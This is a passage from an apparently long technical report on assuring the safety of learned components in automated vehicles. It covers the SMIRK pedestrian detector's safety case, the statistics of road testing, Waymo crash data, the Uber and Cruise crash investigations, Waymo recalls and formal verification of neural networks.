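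The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or fog, but the background obscured the difference between a person and a cone, so the final version processes only the area around the detected object. It is switched off within 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from people.

When the cage rejects a detection, SMIRK doesn't brake and the driver stays in control. The cage therefore reduces ghost braking, one of SMIRK's two hazards, but can only increase the other. The verification on 208,884 unseen images was led by engineers from Infotiv, a partner company, who had not helped develop the network.

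| Measure | Requirement | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network exceeded the limit on false detections without the cage. Adding the cage reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but increased the number of images in which SMIRK missed a pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The number of missed pedestrians is still less than half of what the requirement permits.

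The breakdown by type of pedestrian is more worrying than the total. The construction worker was the only man in the verification data, and misses of male pedestrians rose from 54 to 2,600 when the team added the cage. He accounts for about 92 per cent of the extra misses. Presumably the autoencoder rejected him because nobody in its training data was dressed like him. Borg and colleagues discuss children as the most difficult group, mainly because a distant child takes up few pixels, and conclude that the detector meets all its requirements.

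The team also adopted the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", under which an object the cage rejects once stays rejected, whatever later images show. This is reasonable for a traffic cone, but if the cage wrongly rejected a road worker even once, SMIRK would never brake for that person.

The tests of the complete system did not reveal this problem. The team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, direction and other variables, so that every pair of values occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25, including the four with the construction worker, but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car barely slowed from 58 km/h. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 40 to 11 km/h before the collision.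 In 13 further scenarios with simple shapes, SMIRK never braked for a shape. It also passed every time the scenarios were repeated with small random changes.

### What the SMIRK team leaves open

Borg and colleagues claim to have enough evidence only for this detector on this simulated road, and they warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They have not systematically analysed how the safety case would transfer to a real vehicle, but they expect the stages on data and deployment to change most.

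Using a simulator weakens the evidence on ghost braking in particular. Nothing appeared beside the road unless the team put it there, so the network never encountered dustbins, shadows or advertising posters. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and every shape had that of a simple sphere. The team acknowledges that more realistic signatures could have changed the system test results.

The project also largely removed the record of who had contributed what, because its industrial partners were so reluctant to risk liability. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their work. A company preparing a real safety case would presumably need such a record, if only to show that the people who tested the network had not also built it.

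Even for such a simple road, the safety case required producing and connecting 34 documents and other items. A robotaxi in a city would need a far larger one, which would be harder for an assessor to check.

### Confirmation bias

Leveson objects to the aim of a safety case. People who set out to argue that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias: they tend to look for evidence that it is safe and to read doubtful evidence in its favour. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis.

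The construction worker is a fairly good example of this objection. The SMIRK team published the figures for male pedestrians, but its argument only needed the miss rate to be under 7 per cent, and it was. Nobody can tell from the published case whether the reason was bias or simply the amount of data. Either way, someone looking for a pedestrian for whom SMIRK fails would have checked those figures first.

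One reply is that someone other than the developers should do the checking, as AMLAS already requires for verification. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) gives an example in which this worked. It adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, where the program produces its own data as it trains. The team writes plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of compiling a dataset for each, and the developers don't see the verification plan.

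Imrie and colleagues give the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10 per cent, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the goal 60.2 per cent of the time, collided 7.6 per cent of the time and spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones. The verification team got similar results from 500 random trials, then ran 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6 per cent and time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage to revise the plans.

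The vehicle could have failed on success rate by chance, since one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time would do this badly in about a quarter of such tests. Its time in unsafe zones is a clearer failure. The example is only an illustration designed by the method's inventors, but it shows that a safety case can end in a refusal when testers actively look for failures.

### Flaws that survived review

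Independent testers check the product, and somebody also has to check the argument. The published examples suggest that reviewers can miss fairly plain mistakes.

SMIRK's requirements allow more than one miss in at most 1 per cent of five-image sequences. Borg and colleagues apply a limit of 3 per cent in their results, without explaining the change. With the safety cage the figure was 2.3 per cent, so the detector met the limit in the results but not the one in the requirements. The independent verification accepted this result, and the mismatch remained after peer review, which the team had relied on to check the safety case.

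The delivery vehicle's case has a similar gap. The vehicle is required to spend no more than 20 steps in an unsafe zone, but the evidence is an average of 15.9 steps over many missions, so it could have spent well over 20 steps there in a large number of them. Imrie and colleagues also print two of their formal requirements with the outcomes swapped, so that the vehicle would have to hit the obstacle at least 60 per cent of the time and reach the goal at most 10 per cent of the time. This must be a writing error, because their reported results are the right way round.

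Two research demonstrators can't show how often professional assessors miss such errors, and an assessor may have more time than a journal's reviewer. But these errors are easy to check for, since each check only requires comparing a requirement with the result that supposedly meets it. An auditor checking traceability could confirm that every requirement has a matching result and still miss them. Outsiders can find these errors because the teams published their work, which UL 4600 does not require companies to do.

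### Writing the doubts into the case

Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, builds the search for objections into the safety case. According to Chen and colleagues, developers must record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. They must then refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The aim is confidence that no credible new information would overturn.

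The framework also restricts the kinds of step an argument can use. A step may make a vague claim specific, replace a claim with an equivalent or more useful one, divide it into parts, derive it by calculation, or support it with evidence. If the reasoning behind a step isn't obvious, a "side claim" has to justify it. In SMIRK's case, the step from "the detector is reliable" to "it misses at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres" would need a side claim that 7 per cent is low enough even if the misses are concentrated in one group of people. Having to write that side claim might well have led someone to check it.

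Chen and colleagues at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve found that Assurance 2.0 had no standard way to ensure that a case is complete. They divide the work into three phases (requirements, testing and the period after release) and each phase into steps. For every step, they consider six factors borrowed from quality control in manufacturing: people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment. Developers fill in spreadsheets, and software can draw the diagrams from them. They apply the scheme to end-to-end driving.

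A grid like this makes it harder to forget a whole topic. It does less to reduce bias, because the people who write the claims usually write the defeaters too and can choose ones they know how to answer. Chen and colleagues themselves list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the framework's remaining problems.

One possible defeater for SMIRK is that the safety cage may reject people whose clothes do not appear in the training data. The existing results justify this doubt. To remove it, the team would need far more than eight figures and, eventually, pictures of real people on real roads.

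## Whether testing and road experience can supply the missing evidence

SMIRK's testers counted how often the detector missed a person in a set of simulated images. For a car on sale, the equivalent figure is how often it does something dangerous per hour or mile of real driving. Every approach described so far requires such a figure, if only to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The obvious way to get it is to drive the car on real roads and count the dangerous events.

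### How much a clean record proves

Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of driving *n* hours without one is then e^(−λ*n*). A long clean record would be very unlikely if λ were high, so it is evidence that λ is low. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at confidence *C*, set this probability equal to 1 − *C* and solve for λ:

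λ = −ln(1 − *C*) / *n*

If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/*n* per hour, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. For example, 30,000 hours without a failure would be enough to show a rate below one in 10,000 hours, the limit that Li Bo gave for automated driving.

The ISO 26262 target for random hardware failures at ASIL D is one failure per 100 million hours. Showing this by driving would take 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving by one car. Hardware engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of chips and connectors. ISO 26262 sets no such rate for software, and nobody has a table of failure rates for the parts of a neural network.

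Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, because it would take far too long. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly testers find and fix bugs, don't avoid the problem.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees *n* hours without a failure, should give the system only an even chance of surviving another *n* hours. The chance of surviving *m* more hours is *n*/(*n* + *m*), so to be 95 per cent confident that a system will survive the next 1,000 hours, one must first see it run for 19,000 hours without a failure. They thought that evidence of good engineering practice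 would help, but not enough to establish the highest levels of reliability.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the formula to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by this rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 mph. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, so the required mileage has hardly changed. If one death occurs, the company needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim, which is only that its cars are no worse than the average driver.

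### Retraining, new places and rare scenes

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but retraining can change that rate, so strictly speaking the count should restart with each version.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates that Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, drove about 116 million miles in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. It used three versions of its software in that time, an average of 39 million miles per version. Even if nobody had died, 39 million miles would only show that the death rate was below 7.7 per 100 million miles, which is several times the human average.

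Waymo pools the miles driven by all versions of its system. It notes that researchers do the same when they study automatic emergency braking, and that splitting the data by version makes real differences harder to detect. It approves each new release through a separate internal process. Pooling seems reasonable for judging what the company has achieved so far. The pooled record is also some evidence about the next version, because the same organisation will produce that version in much the same way, but the record can't rule out a new weakness in it.

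Distribution shift causes a similar problem when the software stays the same. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because the company has driven few miles on freeways. A good record on surface streets is weak evidence of safety on freeways.

Rare scenes are harder still, because there can be so many kinds. Suppose a car would handle 1,000 kinds of scene dangerously, and each kind turns up once in 100 million miles. Together they would cause one failure every 100,000 miles. After a million miles, the company would have seen about ten failures, most of them in different kinds of scene. If it fixed all ten, about 990 kinds would remain and the failure rate would drop by only 1 per cent.

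### Ways to need fewer miles

Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for trying to prove safety only by driving. To avoid it, they propose dividing the risk into parts that engineers can measure separately. In their example with three voting sensors, testing each sensor in 1,000 pedestrian encounters replaces about 100,000 faultless stops by the finished car, provided the sensors fail independently. Because a sensor could pass every test by luck, they estimate the miss rate of the one that missed no pedestrians as 1 in 1,002 rather than zero.

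Engineers can also separate how often a dangerous encounter happens from how often the car handles it badly. Suppose somebody steps in front of a car once in 1,000 hours, and the company wants at most one failure to brake in 10 million hours. The car can then fail in at most one encounter out of 10,000. Showing that takes 30,000 encounters without a failure, instead of 30 million hours of ordinary driving, and testers can stage the encounters on a track or in a simulator. But the staged encounters must have the same mix of lighting, clothing and speed as real ones, so engineers need to know what that mix is on real roads.

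Testers usually measure a neural network's errors per image, which are hard to convert into errors per encounter. Suppose a car brakes too late only after five misses in a row. At SMIRK's limit of 7 per cent of images missed, it would fail in about one encounter in 600,000 if the misses were independent, but in one in 14 if the detector missed a given person either in every image or in none. Testers therefore have to measure how the misses cluster or, more simply, count failures per encounter from the start.

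In a simulator, testers can expose a car to dangerous scenes far more often than traffic would, then weight each result by how common the scene is on real roads. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they checked. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests also exposed several previously unknown unsafe scenarios.

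Such tests can reject a poor system quickly, but a pass is less convincing. The estimated failure rate is then so low that a small mistake in the simulator or the weights can cause an error larger than the rate. Ullrich and colleagues recommend moving gradually from simulation back to real roads and improving the simulator along the way, which reduces this error but requires some road driving again.

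The last way to reduce the number of test miles needed is to use what engineers already know as evidence. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes how Kalra and Paddock's calculation prompted other researchers to combine prior evidence with observed miles. Their method, called Conservative Bayesian Inference, starts with a limited prior belief and makes the least favourable assumptions about the rest, so that it doesn't overestimate safety.

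The effect depends heavily on how strong the prior belief is. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure, before any driving, that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10 per cent of belief is that the rate is just above the human rate. The assessor then needs about 76 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that the car is no worse than a human. If the assessor is only 50 per cent sure at the start, the same confidence takes 300 million miles without a death, which is more than Kalra and Paddock's figure. The driving can be shorter only if hazard analysis, component tests and the rest of the safety case have already justified most of the confidence.

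### Waymo's record on injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of average human drivers in the same places, adjusting for the districts where its cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes. The intervals include chance variation in the Waymo count but assume the human rate is known exactly.

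| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Average drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be luck, but they could partly come from how the comparison is made. People don't report all their crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of US injury crashes that go unreported. It doesn't adjust the human rates in the other two rows, which if anything makes its own cars look worse there. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. To test the effect of the cars' age, a study with the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25 million Waymo miles with claims for recent human-driven models only. Waymo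 had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than those models, and 92 per cent fewer than human-driven cars of all ages.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, used a different method. Robotaxi companies have had to report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers read the description of each crash and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent met this test, even with the doubtful ones included. The researchers compared the remaining 64 crashes, from about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, with police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles by human drivers.

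Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with nonfatal injuries the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), which agrees well with Waymo's own figure. This gives some reassurance about the method, but the two studies share many of the same miles, and both rely on Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports. Estimates for smaller groups were much less certain. Only three crashes involved cyclists, giving a ratio of 1.19 with an interval of 0.38 to 3.69, which is compatible with a rate much lower or much higher than the human one. Waymo's longer record now includes 9 cyclist collisions that led to an injury, against 65 expected.

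About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which Teoh and colleagues list as one reason for the lower injury rate. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injuries did. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

Other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or a deployed airbag, and found serious mistakes by other drivers in a large number of them.

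These results can't be extended to other companies, because Waymo is the only US robotaxi operator that publishes enough mileage for such a comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes, but it lacks mileage data, so it can compare only types of crash, not rates. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold in places where Waymo has not yet driven.

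### Deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their formula requires a record with no deaths. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025, when a speeding driver ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. Crash statistics of this kind count such a collision regardless of fault, for both human drivers and Waymo.

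Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles to find a significant difference. The IIHS data support that decision. Human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million. (This is higher than the death rate because one death can involve several vehicles.) Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but average drivers would have averaged only 1.1 over that distance, and would have had none about a third of the time.

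Over 271.3 million miles, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes. Waymo has been in at most three, because it has had three crashes with serious injury or worse, a category that includes deaths. This assumes that it has classified every case. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15 per cent of the time, so the record is some evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes.

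One could infer deaths from more frequent events, such as near misses or injuries. Human drivers in the IIHS data had about 68 involvements in nonfatal injury crashes for each fatal one. If the same ratio held for Waymo, an 82 per cent reduction in injuries would mean an 82 per cent reduction in deaths. But about 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, compared with 17 per cent of those expected for human drivers. Rear-end collisions in a city are presumably less deadly than most crashes, so this estimate would understate the reduction in deaths, though a rare failure such as driving into oncoming traffic could make it an overstatement.

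Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The company ran this test itself, and reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal kinds of crash that only an automated car would have.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Crash statistics show how often cars fail but seldom why, so investigations of individual failures are better evidence of whether an established method could have found the hazard.

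On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board obtained the car's data and published a timeline in its accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classified as | Prediction or action |
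|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the path; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the path; car suppresses braking for one second |
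| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Car sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

The car reported no sensor or system failure. It detected the woman in good time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and so could not work out that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed the system to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

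The car had room to stop. It was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it needed about 42 metres to stop from that speed within its own limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. When it finally detected the emergency, it delayed braking for a second under a rule that Uber had added to prevent ghost braking. It then did not brake hard, because the engineers had allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision completely. Uber had also deactivated the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

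The changing classifications presumably came from a learned component. The other decisions were conventional design choices that engineers could read and review. An ordinary hazard analysis should have found "pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk", and STPA's check for braking that comes too late leads directly to the one-second delay. The NTSB named the operator, who was looking at her phone, as the probable cause. It added that Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly and lacked staff with a background in safety management. The failure was therefore mostly one of management. Uber wasn't doing the analysis, so a better technique would have made little difference.

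### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The engineering report identified no hardware or software failure, so this was again a functional insufficiency. A learned component predicted that the woman would be out of the way in time, and the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane. The car's predictions for her and for the other car then showed that the two might collide, but the system was not designed to consider that. Immediate braking when she landed in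 its lane would have prevented contact, but the car didn't send the braking command until half a second later.

The collision detector wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and Cruise's software was meant to move the car out of the lane after one. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view the whole time. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 units, all with the defect, and listed the collision detection software as the defective component.

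Analysts could have found this hazard with FMEA. A row for the collision detector would include the failure "reports the wrong kind of impact", with the effect that the car drives on when it should stay still. Analysts using STPA would have found the hazard too, because they would have had to consider when pulling over is dangerous. Neither analysis requires knowing what happens inside a neural network. The case also shows that the fallbacks conventional safeguards depend on can be dangerous, since pulling over was supposed to be the safe response. Koopman argues that once the car had lost track of a pedestrian it had probably hit, it should have needed a remote operator's permission to move.

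A road record is useful as evidence only if the company reports its worst events fully. Cruise's management affected what others could learn from the impact, though it didn't cause it. According to a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators, released by Cruise (2024), more than 100 employees knew by the morning after the impact that the car had dragged the woman. In meetings that day, staff played or tried to play a video for officials without pointing out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

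### Waymo's recalls, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo recalled all 672 cars it had at the time. According to its recall report, the software had given the pole a low damage score, meaning it predicted little harm from hitting it, and the map did not show a hard edge between the pole and the road. No part had broken. A correct score or a correct map could have prevented the crash, so a fault tree for "car drives into fixed object" would have joined the two errors with an AND gate. The score probably came from a learned component, while the map was ordinary data that people could check.

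Humanoid Liability reports that Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 followed repeated violations in Austin, where its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. The traffic code already describes this hazard, so finding it required no unusual analysis. The difficulty was verifying that the cars would obey the rule in every arrangement of bus, lights and lanes. It isn't publicly known whether the cars misread the buses or wrongly judged that they could go, so the recall can't be confidently attributed to either learned or conventional software.

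The largest case concerns closed freeway lanes. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because the software did not recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). In November it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 twice on the same day, once for a closely related fault and once because cars did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Hale counts 11 entries into closed lanes and reports that Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways until it has a final remedy (*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

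Again, the hazard arose without a broken part. Applying ISO 21448 should have revealed it, since adding freeways changes the operational design domain and calls for a new search for triggering conditions. Lane closures are an obvious triggering condition and had been known since June. A second recall within five months suggests that the company found it hard to correct the behaviour for every layout of cones and signs, or to verify that it had done so.

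Days before the November recalls, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said the closed-lane fault had caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo's good record on surface streets doesn't contradict the regulator, because it includes no freeway miles. Crash counts also exclude cases where a car drives through a closed lane without hitting a worker.

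## Whether formal methods can supply the missing evidence

Road testing measures how often a car fails in the situations it encounters. Formal verification proves that a stated property holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried. For example, a steering limiter might output either the requested force or a fixed cap, whichever is smaller. A tester could try a million requests, see the output stay within the cap each time, and still not be sure about the next one. A proof can show that the output never exceeds the cap for any request, because the smaller of two numbers is never larger than either.

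A formal proof holds only for the specified property and inputs. An engineer can specify both for a steering limiter in one line.

### What engineers expect of formal methods

Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, asked about formal methods in much more detail than the 2017 survey of safety practitioners. Between August 2017 and March 2019 they collected 216 responses, mostly through online channels that reach engineers and researchers in Europe and North America. Of the respondents, 180 had applied formal methods in at least one field. Half had used them as engineers or consultants, and 72 per cent in an academic setting.

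More respondents planned to use formal methods than had used them before, in every field the survey listed. The increase came from people in industrial roles, while researchers and lecturers expected to use them about as much as before. Intentions are weak evidence of later use, and the survey's recruitment channels probably attracted enthusiasts. Private interest was the strongest motive for using formal methods, and regulators' demands were a minor one.

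Respondents also rated seven obstacles to using formal methods. They rated scalability, meaning use on large and technically mixed systems, as the toughest, followed by skills and education. People who had used formal methods in practice were more worried about scalability than people who knew them only from a course or a laboratory. Keeping proofs up to date worried respondents least. Cost was not on the list, but several people raised it in free-text answers, so Gleirscher and Marmsoler treat it as at least a moderate obstacle without ranking it.

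*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) included cost among the possible limits on the use of formal methods in industry. Of the 170 leading specialists invited, 130 answered. Among them, 71.5 per cent chose engineers' lack of training, 66.9 per cent the limitations of academic tools, and 63.8 per cent the steep learning curve. Only 26.9 per cent chose high cost with no immediate benefit.

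All 130 specialists thought that formal methods could definitely or probably improve system safety, which is unsurprising because they have made careers of them. It is more informative that about two-thirds considered the methods ready for extensive industrial use only to a limited extent. One commented that formal methods for artificial intelligence "hardly exist", although by then researchers had been proving properties of small neural networks for several years.

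### A proof about two neurons

For networks that process images, researchers mostly try to prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given image don't change the network's answer. Let F(x) be the label the network gives to image x. The network is locally robust at the image x₀, with radius ε, if

F(x) = F(x₀) for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

where i runs over all the colour values in the image. A tiny photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. If each can go up one step of brightness, go down one step or stay the same, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with 1,466 digits. Testers can't try them all, but a proof can cover them by calculating with ranges instead of individual values.

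A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how. Let x lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and let

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)
h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x)
y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 0.3. The expression 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2. Adding the two upper limits shows only that y is at most 0.4, which is not enough. That sum would be reached only if both neurons were at 0.2 for the same x, but whenever one is above zero the other is at zero, so the true maximum of y is 0.2.

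Splitting the input range at 0.5 solves the problem. Between 0.4 and 0.5, h₁ is always zero and h₂ is at most 0.2, so y is at most 0.2. Between 0.5 and 0.6, h₂ is always zero and h₁ is at most 0.2, so y is again at most 0.2. Every x falls in one of the two halves, so the property holds. If the engineer had required y to be at most 0.1, a search would have found a counterexample such as x = 0.6, where y is 0.2.

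Each neuron of this kind outputs either zero or a positive number, and splitting handles the two cases separately. If *n* neurons could each be in either state, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to check, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about 10⁹⁰ for 300.

In practice, many neurons stay in one state over a small input range and need no split. Modern tools also track how each neuron depends on the input. In the example, h₁ never exceeds x − 0.4 and h₂ never exceeds 0.6 − x. These limits add up to 0.2 for every x, so the property follows without splitting.

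### Aircraft collision advice

ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, was an early test of such methods. The table of advice its developers had computed took up over two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, to replace it. Each network takes five inputs that describe the two aircraft, such as their speeds and the distance between them, and scores five possible pieces of advice. Engineers can state useful properties in terms of these inputs and outputs, for instance that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

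In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a tool that adapts a standard method for solving linear inequalities and splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when necessary. They used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. They also proved that verifying such properties is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method is fast on every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished.

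The competition now uses 186 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a property, with a time limit of 116 seconds for each pair. In 2026 three tools settled all 186, proving that the property holds for 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47, about a quarter. The time limits add up to six hours, so a team could repeat every proof after each retraining, whereas strictly speaking it would have to restart a count of road miles from zero.

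### The 2026 competition

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. In 2026 the competition ranked 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94 per cent), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Nearly a third of the problems came from a single benchmark on classifying sentences, so the total obscures large differences between benchmarks. The table shows the winner's results on six of the others.

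| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision advice | 13,000 | Advice obeys a stated rule | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Estimate responds sensibly to changed sensor readings | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG16 photograph classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to chosen pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
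| YOLO object detector, much reduced | – | Detector still finds the object after small changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives changes of one brightness step | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | Label survives changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size alone doesn't make a network hard to verify. The winner proved every property tested on a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties concerned a change to a single pixel. For transformers about 2,000 times smaller, it left more than a third of the problems unsettled, because transformers' internal calculations are harder to bound. This matters for cars because Kirchner and colleagues propose using transformers to combine sensor data.

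The YOLO benchmark is the most similar to SMIRK's pedestrian detector, but its images measure only 52 by 52 pixels. For traffic signs, the winning tool proved none of the 45 cases and found a counterexample in 36. The tool searched for these worst cases, so they don't show how often a real camera would produce such an image.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then tends to make more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. A network trained to withstand changes of two brightness steps classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and provably stayed correct under such changes on 66.0 per cent. When the same design was trained for eight steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. A pedestrian detector that lost that much accuracy would miss far more people in ordinary images.

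The verification tools are themselves programs, and they sometimes give wrong results. The organisers recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for 8 of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. However, that benchmark leaves out most images with a counterexample, so it can hardly expose a false proof. ACT also had ten incorrect results elsewhere.

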